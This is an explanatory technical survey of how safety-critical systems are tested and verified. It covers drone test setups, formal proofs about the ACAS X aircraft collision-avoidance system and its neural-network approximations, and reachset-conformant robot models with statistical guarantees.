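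The drone's swapped bytes cause failures in the software setup and in flight but not in the hardware setup, which points to the code that reads the sensor. If custom test hardware had made the hardware setup fail too, the fault would have been harder to locate.

Before the first flight, however, this comparison can be misleading. The swapped bytes and the two timing changes all fail in the software setup and pass in the hardware setup, but the swapped bytes crash the real drone, while the timing changes are harmless. An engineer with only the two simulated setups would have to investigate each failure further. In this study, the hardware setup also revealed no faults that the software setup had missed.

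Differences between setups are not valuable in themselves, either. The emulator's inaccurate timing made the software setup differ more from the others, but its only effect on the results was two false alarms. A more precise rule would be to include the real version of each part of the system in at least one setup, so that its faults can appear, and to replace it with a model in another, so that engineers can trace those faults.

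Running time also affects the choice of setup. A companion report of the same title by Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025) explains how to repeat the tests. Simulating the ten-second flight took up to 12 hours in the software setup and less than a couple of hours in the hardware setup, even though the software setup is more abstract. But the software setup runs on an ordinary computer without a drone, so a team could run many tests at once. Combining setups can also save time. *SimFusion* (2026) used a simple and a detailed driving simulator together and found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed one alone.

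### Limits of the study and later evidence

The researchers chose the ten faults partly to bring out differences between the setups, so the counts are not estimates of how many faults each setup would find in ordinary development. All the faults were in the software, and the simulated setups shared one physics model, so the study could not show what happens when the physics model is wrong. Timing also matters more for a light drone, which reacts quickly, than for a slower machine. Using a single flight path is less of a limitation for the swapped bytes, because no flight path can expose faulty code that does not run.

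The 2025 report comes from the same team, and no other team appears to have published a replication. Other studies have compared simulated and physical results, but without separating the software and hardware setups. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested a robot that navigates with a neural network. Simulation predicted about two-thirds of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail, but missed 28 others. Differences in friction, lighting, sensor noise or camera behaviour may explain the misses.

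In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) checked for false alarms in a similar way. They tested a search-and-rescue drone's software in more than 11,000 simulated flights, looking for faults when the drone changed flight modes. They then retried six of the failures on a physical drone, and four recurred. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying on, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash.

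Both failures that did not recur involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone should not cross. After crossing it in simulation, the drone ignored or was slow to respond to a pilot's attempt to take control. The physical drone handed over control as intended, although it often registered a crossing earlier than the researchers expected. Chambers and colleagues flew only the tests that had failed in simulation, so they could not tell how many faults the simulator had missed.

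## Proofs about the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X

Each drone test covered one flight, but a collision avoidance system for airliners has to work in any encounter between two aircraft. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. They proved a rule for when its advice is safe, then compared the rule with the advice ACAS X would give in hundreds of billions of situations. The advice conflicted with the rule in about 15 billion of them. When they loosened the rule to allow for later corrections, it conflicted in fewer than 1 billion.

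### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X tells pilots how fast to climb or descend, but never tells them to turn. Its instructions, called advisories, include "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". In an encounter with a single other aircraft, ACAS X can issue any of 16 advisories, or none. The aim is to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) of each other horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft.

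The designers computed the advice in advance using a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next states with stated probabilities. A near-collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, because pilots are unlikely to accept a system that keeps interrupting them. A computer then scores every advisory in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula as

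Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′, and γ gives less weight to later rewards. The computer starts with all scores at zero and applies the formula repeatedly.

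The resulting table covers 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 combinations of previous advisory and pilot response, and 698,819 horizontal situations, for a total of 648,591,384,375 states. ACAS X stores the scores in two smaller tables with about 39 million points in all. In flight, it interpolates between neighbouring points and picks the advisory with the highest score.

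A direct proof would have to follow the aircraft through all parts of this table. Neighbouring entries can differ arbitrarily, so symmetry does not reduce the work, and interpolation adds more cases. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "do not climb" scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, "climb" and "descend" both score 5, so ACAS X chooses "do not climb", even though it is not the best advisory at either point. ACAS X also cannot prevent every near-collision, because two aircraft can already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

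In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) analysed a probabilistic model based on the designers' own. Such an analysis inherits many of the designers' assumptions, and engineers have to repeat it for each version of ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues instead wrote an independent model, so an error in the designers' model could show up as a disagreement between the two.

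### The region in which an advisory is safe

The independent model describes the motion of the aircraft with three equations:

r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a.

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, r_v is the speed at which that distance shrinks, and h is the intruder's height above the ownship. The variable v is the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a is its vertical acceleration. A dash denotes a rate of change. The model is a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions by ACAS X and the pilot.

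The model rests on several assumptions:

- Both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is also constant.
- ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay, normally 5 seconds, and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching the advised vertical speed. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of gravity.
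- Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down, but only up to a stated limit.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. Of all the ways to obey it, one keeps the aircraft lowest: the pilot accelerates as gently as the model allows, then holds exactly 1,500 ft/min. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained on this path after t seconds is

vt + at²/2 while the aircraft is speeding up, and
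v₁t − (v₁ − v)²/2a after that,

where v is the vertical speed at the start and v₁ is the advised speed. Every other way of obeying keeps the ownship on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than 100 ft below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. For a descent, the same reasoning applies upside down.

The theorem has the form

start ∧ L → [(advise; fly)*] apart.

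"Start" stands for basic conditions, such as a nonnegative closing speed, and L means the intruder is in the safe region for the current advisory. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of repetitions. In each repetition, ACAS X keeps its advisory or switches to another that satisfies L, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. "Apart" means |r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft.

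Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof. The delay, accelerations and distances appear as symbols, so the result holds for other values and for later versions of ACAS X. They first defined L with the phrase "for every time t", which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate billions of times. They then wrote L as a set of inequalities without that phrase and proved the two definitions equivalent.

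### A "do not climb" that creates a conflict

The comparison with the real table revealed encounters that ACAS X made worse. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe one in which two aircraft fly head-on, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The intruder starts 1,200 ft above the ownship and descends at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s), while the ownship climbs at the same rate. They come within 500 ft horizontally after 19.4 seconds and pass each other after 22.2 seconds. The table below gives their heights above the ownship's starting height.

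| | After 19.4 s | After 22.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 228 ft | 89 ft |
| Ownship with no advisory | 972 ft | 1,111 ft |
| Ownship told "do not climb" | 155 ft | 155 ft |
| Ownship told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | at least 486 ft | at least 556 ft |

With no advisory, the ownship would pass more than 700 ft above the intruder. But ACAS X advises "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, slowing the climb at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the ownship levels off after gaining 155 ft. The intruder then descends through the ownship's altitude, and the aircraft pass less than 70 ft apart vertically. An advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more would have been safe, because even the lowest path that complies with it stays at least 258 ft above the intruder.

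ACAS X could still prevent the near-collision by changing its advisory in time, but the aircraft were not heading for one before ACAS X intervened. The researchers traced the problem mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers were already improving that estimate. The ACAS X team had also independently discovered a very similar "do not climb" error through simulation.

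### Comparing the table with the proved region

In a first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on states in an older version of the table. In 44,306 of them, or about 1%, the advisory fell outside the safe region. The intruder was too close for any advisory to help in 11,524 of these states, and a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782. In later comparisons, they counted a state as a conflict only if a different advisory would have been safe. They checked the next version of the table at every grid point.

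| Rule | States | Conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory safe if followed forever, pilot reacts at once | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion | 2.4% |
| Advisory safe if followed forever, pilot reacts after 3 seconds | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion | 2.3% |
| A later advisory may correct the first | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million | 0.005% to 0.14% |

The slower pilot causes slightly fewer conflicts because a longer delay leaves more states in which no advisory satisfies the rule, and those states do not count as conflicts. The lower number therefore doesn't mean that a slow reaction is safer. The other 97.7% of states include those with no such advisory, so not all of them are safe.

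The percentages also depend on which states the researchers included. The 2016 paper again reports about 15 billion conflicts with the stricter rule, but reports checking only the roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not previously issued an advisory, which would make the share nearly 8%. A share of grid points is not a probability of danger, because aircraft encounter some states far more often than others.

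Many of the conflicts arose because the rule is strict. It assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. When the researchers simulated encounters based on the conflicts, the full system resolved many of them with later advisories. The rule also assumes that an intruder climbing or descending fast will keep doing so, although real aircraft may be more likely to level off.

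Other conflicts pointed to real weaknesses in the advice. In some, the advisory prohibited safe vertical speeds and permitted some unsafe ones. In others, ACAS X did not issue an advisory soon enough. In one such case, two aircraft 17,500 ft apart were closing at 2,350 ft/s, so waiting even one second for an advisory could make a near-collision unavoidable. The papers do not report how many conflicts were real hazards.

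The comparison could also miss faults because it did not examine the interpolated scores between grid points, sensor errors, or the adjustments that ACAS X makes for nearby ground and for other aircraft that carry it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The comparison also does not show that the software on an aircraft follows the specification, and different organisations write the two. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) presents a tool that helps engineers generate tests to check this.

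### Advisories that a later one can correct

The designers of ACAS X regarded many of the conflicts as false alarms, so Jeannin and colleagues developed a looser rule that accepts any "safeable" advisory. An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe.

For an advisory to climb, the rule calculates the lowest and highest positions that the ownship could reach before the pilot starts to follow a second advisory. The advisory passes if the ownship avoids the intruder up to that time and can still avoid it afterwards, either with the strongest climb from the lowest position or with the strongest descent from the highest. This calculation needs a new assumption, an upper limit on how hard the pilot climbs, because a climb that is too strong would be harder to reverse into a descent.

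The checks covered 16 combinations of delay and acceleration and took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. With delays of 5 seconds for the first advisory and 7 for the second, there were 32 million conflicts if the pilot barely accelerated before complying and then complied exactly. With the same delays, there were 899 million conflicts, 28 times as many, if the pilot could accelerate at up to 0.5 g before complying and could also comply more forcefully than necessary.

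One remaining conflict does not depend on extreme piloting. The intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. Its strongest descent advisory is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship, and 7 seconds later it is too late to reverse into a climb. An immediate advisory to stop descending or to climb would have left a way to avoid the conflict. Jeannin and colleagues gave such encounters to the developers as test cases.

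The looser rule can still raise false alarms, because it requires a single second advisory, chosen in advance, to be adequate, even though the real system chooses that advisory later, based on how the pilot has flown.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

An intruder's pilot may also react to the danger, possibly in an unhelpful way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a game between two players. In each round, ACAS X issues an advisory and the ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration. The intruder's pilot then independently chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The proof has to cover the worst choices the intruder's pilot could make, even though a real pilot would make them only by mistake.

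The theorem guarantees that the ownship has a winning strategy under certain conditions, meaning that some manoeuvre always avoids a near-collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. This guarantee is weaker in one respect than the earlier one, which covers every way of obeying a safe advisory, because the pilot still has to choose the right manoeuvre.

The models also limit how the intruder can move. In those with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder's vertical acceleration must be small enough for the ownship to overcome, and another model allows limited changes of horizontal direction. Without such limits, safety could not be proved, because a more manoeuvrable intruder could chase the ownship into a near-collision.

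### Transferring a proof between versions of a model

Each change to the model required more work in the theorem prover, even when it only rewrote the same condition in a different way. In the simplest ACAS X model, replacing the definition of L that uses "for every time t" with the inequalities took more than 200 proof commands. The prover's usual replacement rule did not apply because it works only for expressions that are always equivalent, and these two definitions are equivalent only under the conditions in "start".

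*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduced this to 16 commands. Its method uses refinement, which means proving that the old model over-approximates the new one, so the old safety proof still holds. For ACAS X, the engineer has to prove only that the "start" conditions still hold at the point in the loop where the replacement happens. This is easy because they mostly concern constants. The method then extends the result to the whole model automatically.

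The method cannot directly transfer a proof to a model with additional behaviour, such as one in which a previously steady intruder can manoeuvre.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The score table is large relative to the memory of certified aircraft computers. Engineers can compress it about a thousandfold by training neural networks to approximate the scores, but the approximate scores sometimes lead to different advisories. A proof about the original table therefore does not apply to the networks.

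Julian and Kochenderfer studied this problem with two simplified, open versions of ACAS X, which they wrote because parts of the real system were still under development and not public. Their results do not establish the safety of the deployed system. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The nine networks in VerticalCAS compress a 1.22 GB table of scores to 103 KB and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The networks receive a few numbers, such as relative height and vertical speed, rather than camera images.

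The researchers over-approximated the networks and the aircraft together:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, use a network verification tool called ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
2. Start with all the cells that an encounter could be in before the system acts.
3. For each of these cells and each of its possible advisories, calculate bounds on the aircraft's positions and speeds one second later. Mark every cell that overlaps those bounds as reachable.
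4. Repeat the third step from the newly marked cells. If a near-collision cell becomes reachable, the proof fails. If the set of reachable cells stops changing without including one, the system is safe for all time under the model's assumptions.

The method treats every advisory found in a cell as possible anywhere in that cell. This can cause false alarms, as merging floor cells did in the robot example.

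For VerticalCAS, the researchers used 653,600 cells and assumed that the intruder flew level. ReluVal needed about 5.5 hours of processor time. The researchers first assumed that the pilot obeyed each advisory with exactly the expected acceleration, 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent, and then allowed increasing deviations from it.

| Allowed deviation | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft meet horizontally | Proved safe |
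|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | no |

With a deviation of 5 ft/s², the proof covers all the accelerations that the designers' model allows for a pilot obeying an advisory. For a pilot without an advisory, the model allows accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s², but the proof covers only those up to 8 ft/s².

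With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, near-collisions were reachable even when acceleration did not deviate. The network might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an older advisory to climb. Once the ownship had climbed past the intruder, the network could switch to advising a climb just as the pilot began to descend. Blocking a second reversal of direction made the proof succeed again.

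HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft with exact turn rates and a slightly slower intruder, but it failed when the researchers allowed small deviations from those turn rates. After they retrained the networks with a smaller penalty for issuing advisories, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks interrupt the pilot more often.

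Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe for aircraft flying at equal speeds, or with position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. In many cells, the position error allowed the network to advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. The model therefore included runs in which the advice kept switching between the two until the aircraft nearly collided. The researchers suggest penalising or blocking such reversals, as they did for VerticalCAS.

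## Simple robot models that enclose every measurement

The ACAS X proofs hold only within assumed limits, such as how far a pilot's acceleration may differ from the expected value. For a robot in a laboratory, engineers can set such limits from measurements. They keep the model simple, record what the robot does, and add just enough uncertainty for the model's predictions to enclose every recording.

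Suppose a model predicts that a robot stops 0.50 m after it starts to brake, while measured stops range from 0.47 to 0.56 m. An engineer wants to know whether the robot would stop before hitting a wall 0.60 m or 0.55 m away, and whether it always travels the 0.45 m it needs to clear a doorway. The answers depend on which stopping distances the model allows.

| Stopping distance in the model | Wall at 0.60 m | Wall at 0.55 m | Doorway |
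|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.50 m | verified | verified: missed fault | verified |
| 0.47 to 0.56 m | verified | not verified | verified |
| 0.44 to 0.56 m | verified | not verified | false alarm |
| 0.40 to 0.65 m | false alarm | not verified | false alarm |

The robot once stopped at 0.56 m, so a model that encloses every measurement should not verify that it stops before the wall at 0.55 m. Widening the prediction of 0.50 m equally on both sides gives the interval from 0.44 to 0.56 m. Moving the centre to 0.515 m gives the narrower interval in the second row. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) describes the same range of models, from too small to match the real system to too big to verify anything. The best model has just enough nondeterminism to match the real system.

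### Reachable sets and reachset conformance

The reachable set of a model is the set of all outputs that it can produce at a given time, for a given starting state and input. Outputs are the quantities that engineers measure, such as position or force, and the input is the sequence of commands. M is a reachset-conformant model of a system S if

Reach(S, u, t) ⊆ Reach(M, u, t) for every input u and every time t.

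Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016) introduced this relation in *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata*. Nobody can compute the left-hand side for a real robot, so engineers check instead that each measured output lies in the set the model predicts for that time and input.

A safety property specifies which outputs are forbidden at each time. If an over-approximating model cannot reach a forbidden output, neither can the system. Roehm and colleagues also proved the converse, that if every safety property of the model carries over to the system, the system's outputs never leave the model's reachable set. One such property forbids all outputs outside that set. The model satisfies it by definition, so the system must too. Therefore, no weaker relation transfers every safety property.

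### Trace conformance and simulation relations

Reachset conformance treats each moment separately. Suppose a modelled arm is either 1 cm above its target at two successive measurements or 1 cm below it at both, while the real arm is sometimes 1 cm above at the first and 1 cm below at the second. The model conforms because it allows the real arm's height at each measurement. A proof that the modelled arm stays within 2 cm of its target therefore also holds for the real arm, but a proof that it moves less than 1 cm between the measurements does not, because the real arm can move 2 cm.

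Trace conformance excludes this model because it requires the model to reproduce every sequence of outputs as a whole. It is the over-approximation condition R ⊆ M, with each run described by its outputs, and is closely related to input-output conformance for discrete systems. Simulation relations are stricter because they compare internal states as well as outputs. Engineers can establish one from recordings only if they can measure every state, so they cannot do this for an arm that measures its joint angles but only estimates their speeds.

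Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, argue that reachset conformance, the weakest relation, allows simpler models and smaller uncertainties. A newer comparison gives little support to the claim about uncertainties. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fitted models of all three kinds to 200 runs of a simulated quadrotor. The reachable sets of the trace-conformant models were only about 1% wider than those of the reachset-conformant ones. The trace-conformant models reproduced 97% of new runs in full, while the reachset-conformant ones reproduced none. With runs of 20 steps, trace conformance took 5 seconds to compute on average, compared with 98 for reachset conformance. Simulation conformance made the sets 67% wider.

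### Finding the smallest sets

Conformance synthesis is the automatic search for a conformant model with small reachable sets. Its unknowns are the model's parameters p, such as a robot's mass and stiffness, and the uncertainty sets U, which bound disturbances and sensor errors. The problem is to

minimise the total size of Y(p, U, t) over all recorded runs and times,
subject to y(t) ∈ Y(p, U, t) for every measurement y(t),

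where Y is the reachable set of outputs. Without the constraint, the best answer would be no uncertainty at all. Without the minimisation, a model that allows everything would do.

Researchers often describe the uncertainty sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₙ, called generators, and it contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₙgₙ, with each β between −1 and 1.

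One generator gives a line segment. In a plane, two generators usually give a parallelogram and three a hexagon. Zonotopes suit linear models because they are easy to move forward in time. Each step transforms the centre and the generators separately, and a new disturbance adds generators to the list.

Suppose the engineer fixes the model's parameters and the direction of each generator, leaving only the centres and the generators' lengths α to find. The size of a zonotope, measured as the sum of its widths along the axes, is then a weighted sum of the lengths. A measurement y lies inside if y − c = β₁α₁g₁ + … + βₙαₙgₙ. The products βα are not linear, but replacing each one with a new variable b gives

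y − c = b₁g₁ + … + bₙgₙ, with −αᵢ ≤ bᵢ ≤ αᵢ for each i,

which is linear in all the unknowns. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, for which efficient standard software exists.

For example, let a robot's position drift by up to w centimetres per step, and let its sensor be wrong by up to v centimetres. The reachable set extends w + v to either side of the predicted position after one step and 2w + v after two. If the recordings deviate by up to 2 cm and then 3 cm, the program minimises 3w + 2v subject to w + v ≥ 2 and 2w + v ≥ 3. The solution is w = v = 1, which fits both deviations exactly. Attributing all the error to the sensor, with w = 0 and v = 3, would also enclose the data but make the set after one step 1 cm wider than necessary on each side. The two models differ far more beyond the recording. After ten steps, the model with w = v = 1 allows a deviation of 11 cm, while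 the sensor-only model still allows 3 cm.

The linear program cannot solve for mass and stiffness, because they affect later steps nonlinearly. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, therefore tried different parameter values in an outer loop and used the linear program to find the smallest uncertainty for each set of values. To fit a model to driving data from a real automated vehicle, Roehm and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next trial based on the results of earlier ones.

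Lützow and Althoff point out that the verification tool must also compute reachable sets at least as large as those used for fitting. Otherwise, a measurement could lie inside the fitted set but outside the set the tool checks.

### Two robots striking a board

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) applied conformance synthesis to robots that touch a surface. Contact is hard to model because the forces on the robot change abruptly. The experiments used two robots with three joints each, robot A with a reach of 76 cm and robot B with a reach of 104 cm. Each robot struck a wooden board and then withdrew, five times at each of seven speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s. Each run lasted two seconds and produced 2,000 measurements of height, contact force, sideways position and tilt.

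Like the ACAS X models, the model is a hybrid system. It has two modes, contact and no contact. In both, the robot moves vertically like a mass m on a spring and a damper:

z″ = (F + f)/m, where F = k(z₀ − z) + d(v₀ − v).

The height and vertical speed of the robot's tip are z and v, their commanded values are z₀ and v₀, and the controller's stiffness and damping are k and d. The contact force f is zero in free motion. During contact, it is the force from a second spring and damper that represent the board. The model leaves out the individual joints, the motors and the mounting. Tang and Althoff allowed uncertainty in the motion, in the readings, and in the robot's state just after contact begins.

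The table shows how much error each of the four fitted models allows in the height and force readings during contact, on either side of a centre. The program chose both the centre and the allowed error.

| Runs used for fitting | Height | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of robot A, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | ±0.27 mm | ±154 N | Encloses all 15 runs at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, but not those at 0.25 m/s |
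| The same 10, with more weight on force | ±0.19 mm | ±89 N | As above |
| The same 10, plus one of A at 0.25 m/s | ±0.29 mm | ±240 N | Encloses A's runs at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s |
| The same 10, plus one of B at 0.2 m/s | ±1.3 mm | ±153 N | Encloses both robots' runs at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, apart from a brief miss on B |

In the brief miss, robot B's height was outside the predicted set by less than 0.2 mm, for 0.05 seconds.

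The first two models handled new speeds, but these all lay between the two speeds used for fitting. At 0.25 m/s, the impact tilted the robot's mounting, an effect that neither the model nor the data included. Adding one fast run to the data was enough for the model to enclose this effect, but it increased the allowance for force by 56%.

A conformant model can also be too loose to be useful. Forces above 300 N may damage the robots' parts, and the first model allows a force error of ±154 N, a band about 300 N wide. Giving force more weight in the second model narrowed the band but moved some of the uncertainty to the start of contact, where the model allows errors of ±72 N in force and ±0.16 m/s in vertical speed. Tang and Althoff suggest using the first model to verify position and the second to verify force.

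The models for normal speeds needed only 20 seconds of recorded motion, and including robot B required two more seconds. Five runs at each of the five normal speeds would have meant 25 runs per robot and still left the speeds in between untested. Tang and Althoff did not measure how much working time the method saves, but they note that conventional retesting can take hours after even a minor change. The method replaces some of the testing effort with computation. Solving the linear program once took 229 or 806 seconds, depending on the formulation, and the outer loop often solves it hundreds of times. To speed up the search for parameters, Tang and Althoff suggest using only some of the measurements, then solving the program again with all of them.

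### More detail or more uncertainty

Tang and Althoff could have added the tilting mounting to their model instead of enclosing its effects. Liu and colleagues compared models with different amounts of detail for a six-joint arm. Their simplest model described only the motion of each joint. Others added the program that estimates the joint's speed, the communication delay of a few milliseconds, or both. The researchers fitted every model to the same 33 minutes of recorded motion. For the first joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets were about 93% smaller than the simplest model's.

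Model detail mattered even more when Liu and colleagues used the models to design a controller. An optimiser chose settings to minimise the arm's tracking error. With the models that left out the delay, its settings were so aggressive that the real arm became unstable, although those models had enclosed all the recorded data. In the models with the delay, such settings made the reachable sets grow very large, so the optimiser avoided them. Liu and colleagues give two explanations: reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the real arm, and the recordings may not have included the relevant behaviour.

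### Guarantees for new runs

The unstable arm illustrates the main objection to these models, that enclosing past measurements proves nothing about the next one. The method's developers accept this, and Lützow and Althoff write that finite samples can only check conformance, not prove it. Tang and Althoff used software that Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, describes as transferring results to all previous observations.

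The number of recorded runs can be used to bound the chance that a new run will fall outside the model. Suppose the braking robot's range of 0.47 to 0.56 m comes from ten stops, and the next stop happens under the same conditions. Each of the eleven stops is equally likely to be the longest, and equally likely to be the shortest, so the chance that the new stop lies outside the range of the other ten is at most 2/11, or about 18%. With 199 recorded stops, the chance is at most 1%.

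Lützow and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for all three conformance relations. Two stops determine the braking interval, and at most d runs determine the solution of a linear program that has d unknown lengths. (The auxiliary variables b do not count.) With n recorded runs, the average chance that the model conforms to a new run is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

This is an average over all the data sets that the engineers might have recorded, and theirs may be an unlucky one. A second bound allows for that. The probability that the model conforms to at least a share 1 − ε of new runs is at least

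1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For the braking robot, d = 2, and 130 stops give 99% confidence that the interval contains at least 95% of future stops. For a pendulum model with five unknown lengths, 500 runs give more than 99.9999% confidence in the same share. Raising the share to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

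The researchers checked the second bound by fitting 2,400 pendulum models to simulated data. Only 5 enclosed less than the share guaranteed with 99% confidence, although the guarantee allowed for 24. They also fitted models to 200 short stretches of recorded motion from a KUKA industrial robot. These models enclosed about 98% of new stretches on average, above the guaranteed average of 97%.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

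- The recorded runs and the new run are independent samples from the same distribution. If testers choose their runs deliberately, the guarantee applies to runs chosen in the same way. It does not cover a worn motor, a different floor or a new controller.
- The engineers fix the basic model and the directions of the generators in advance, so the program fits only the lengths.
- The linear program has a single best solution, and the runs that determine it would give the same solution on their own.
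- If the sensors are noisy, the guarantee concerns their readings and not the robot's true position.

The contact experiment does not meet these conditions. Tang and Althoff chose the speeds deliberately and fitted the mass and stiffness along with the uncertainty. Ten runs would also be too few, because the bounds are uninformative unless n is greater than d, and the contact mode alone has 14 unknown lengths.

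Rare events remain a problem even when the assumptions hold. With five unknown lengths, it takes about five million runs to bring the average chance of a miss below one in a million. A run outside the predicted set is not necessarily dangerous, but the proof does not cover it.

### Simulation-gap functions

If engineers can assume that the model's error changes smoothly, they can bound it for every state instead of for most runs. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, did this for the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator. Given a state x and a command u, the simple model predicts the next state f(x, u), and the simulator computes a slightly different one, f̂(x, u). A simulation-gap function γ is a numerical bound on the difference:

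|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) for every state x and command u in the chosen range.

The researchers sample states and commands closely enough to cover the whole range, and train a neural network whose output is at least as large as the gap at every sample. They add a margin to cover the points in between, based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the gap and the network's output can change. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle, but a new controller designed after adding the bound γ to the model brought it safely to the target.

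Covering every state makes the bound loose. By the paper's formula, the margin for this robot is about 0.2 m, nearly twice the largest gap that the network gives at the samples (0.11 m), while the simple model moves at most 0.3 m along each axis in one step. Closer sampling would reduce the margin, but with two position coordinates and two commands, halving the spacing takes 16 times as many samples. The method also estimates one of the Lipschitz constants from data, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee. Even a correct bound covers only the gap between the model and the simulator, not the reality gap between the simulator and a physical robot.

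### Changing and combining models

Engineers often replace a part or update the software after fitting a model, so new runs no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proposes enlarging the uncertainty sets cautiously as soon as the design changes. Engineers can then use measurements of the changed system to recalibrate the sets without repeating the whole fitting process. The researchers demonstrated this on a test bench for car brakes, which included a hydraulic unit they modelled only from its recorded inputs and outputs.

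They also proved that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Engineers can therefore analyse each version of each part separately. With five parts and four versions of each, that takes 20 analyses instead of the 1,024 needed to check every combination. The statistical guarantees also combine, but they become weaker. If each of five models misses 1% of runs, the combined model could miss up to 5%.

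## An aircraft steered by a neural network's view of the taxiway

Tang and Althoff could enclose a robot's behaviour in a simple model because they only had to predict a few measurements, such as height and force. A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, which depend on the light and the weather as well as on where the camera is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves images out of its model. It analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, and replaces the system's camera and neural network with a table of how often the network is right or wrong.

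### Camera, network and controller

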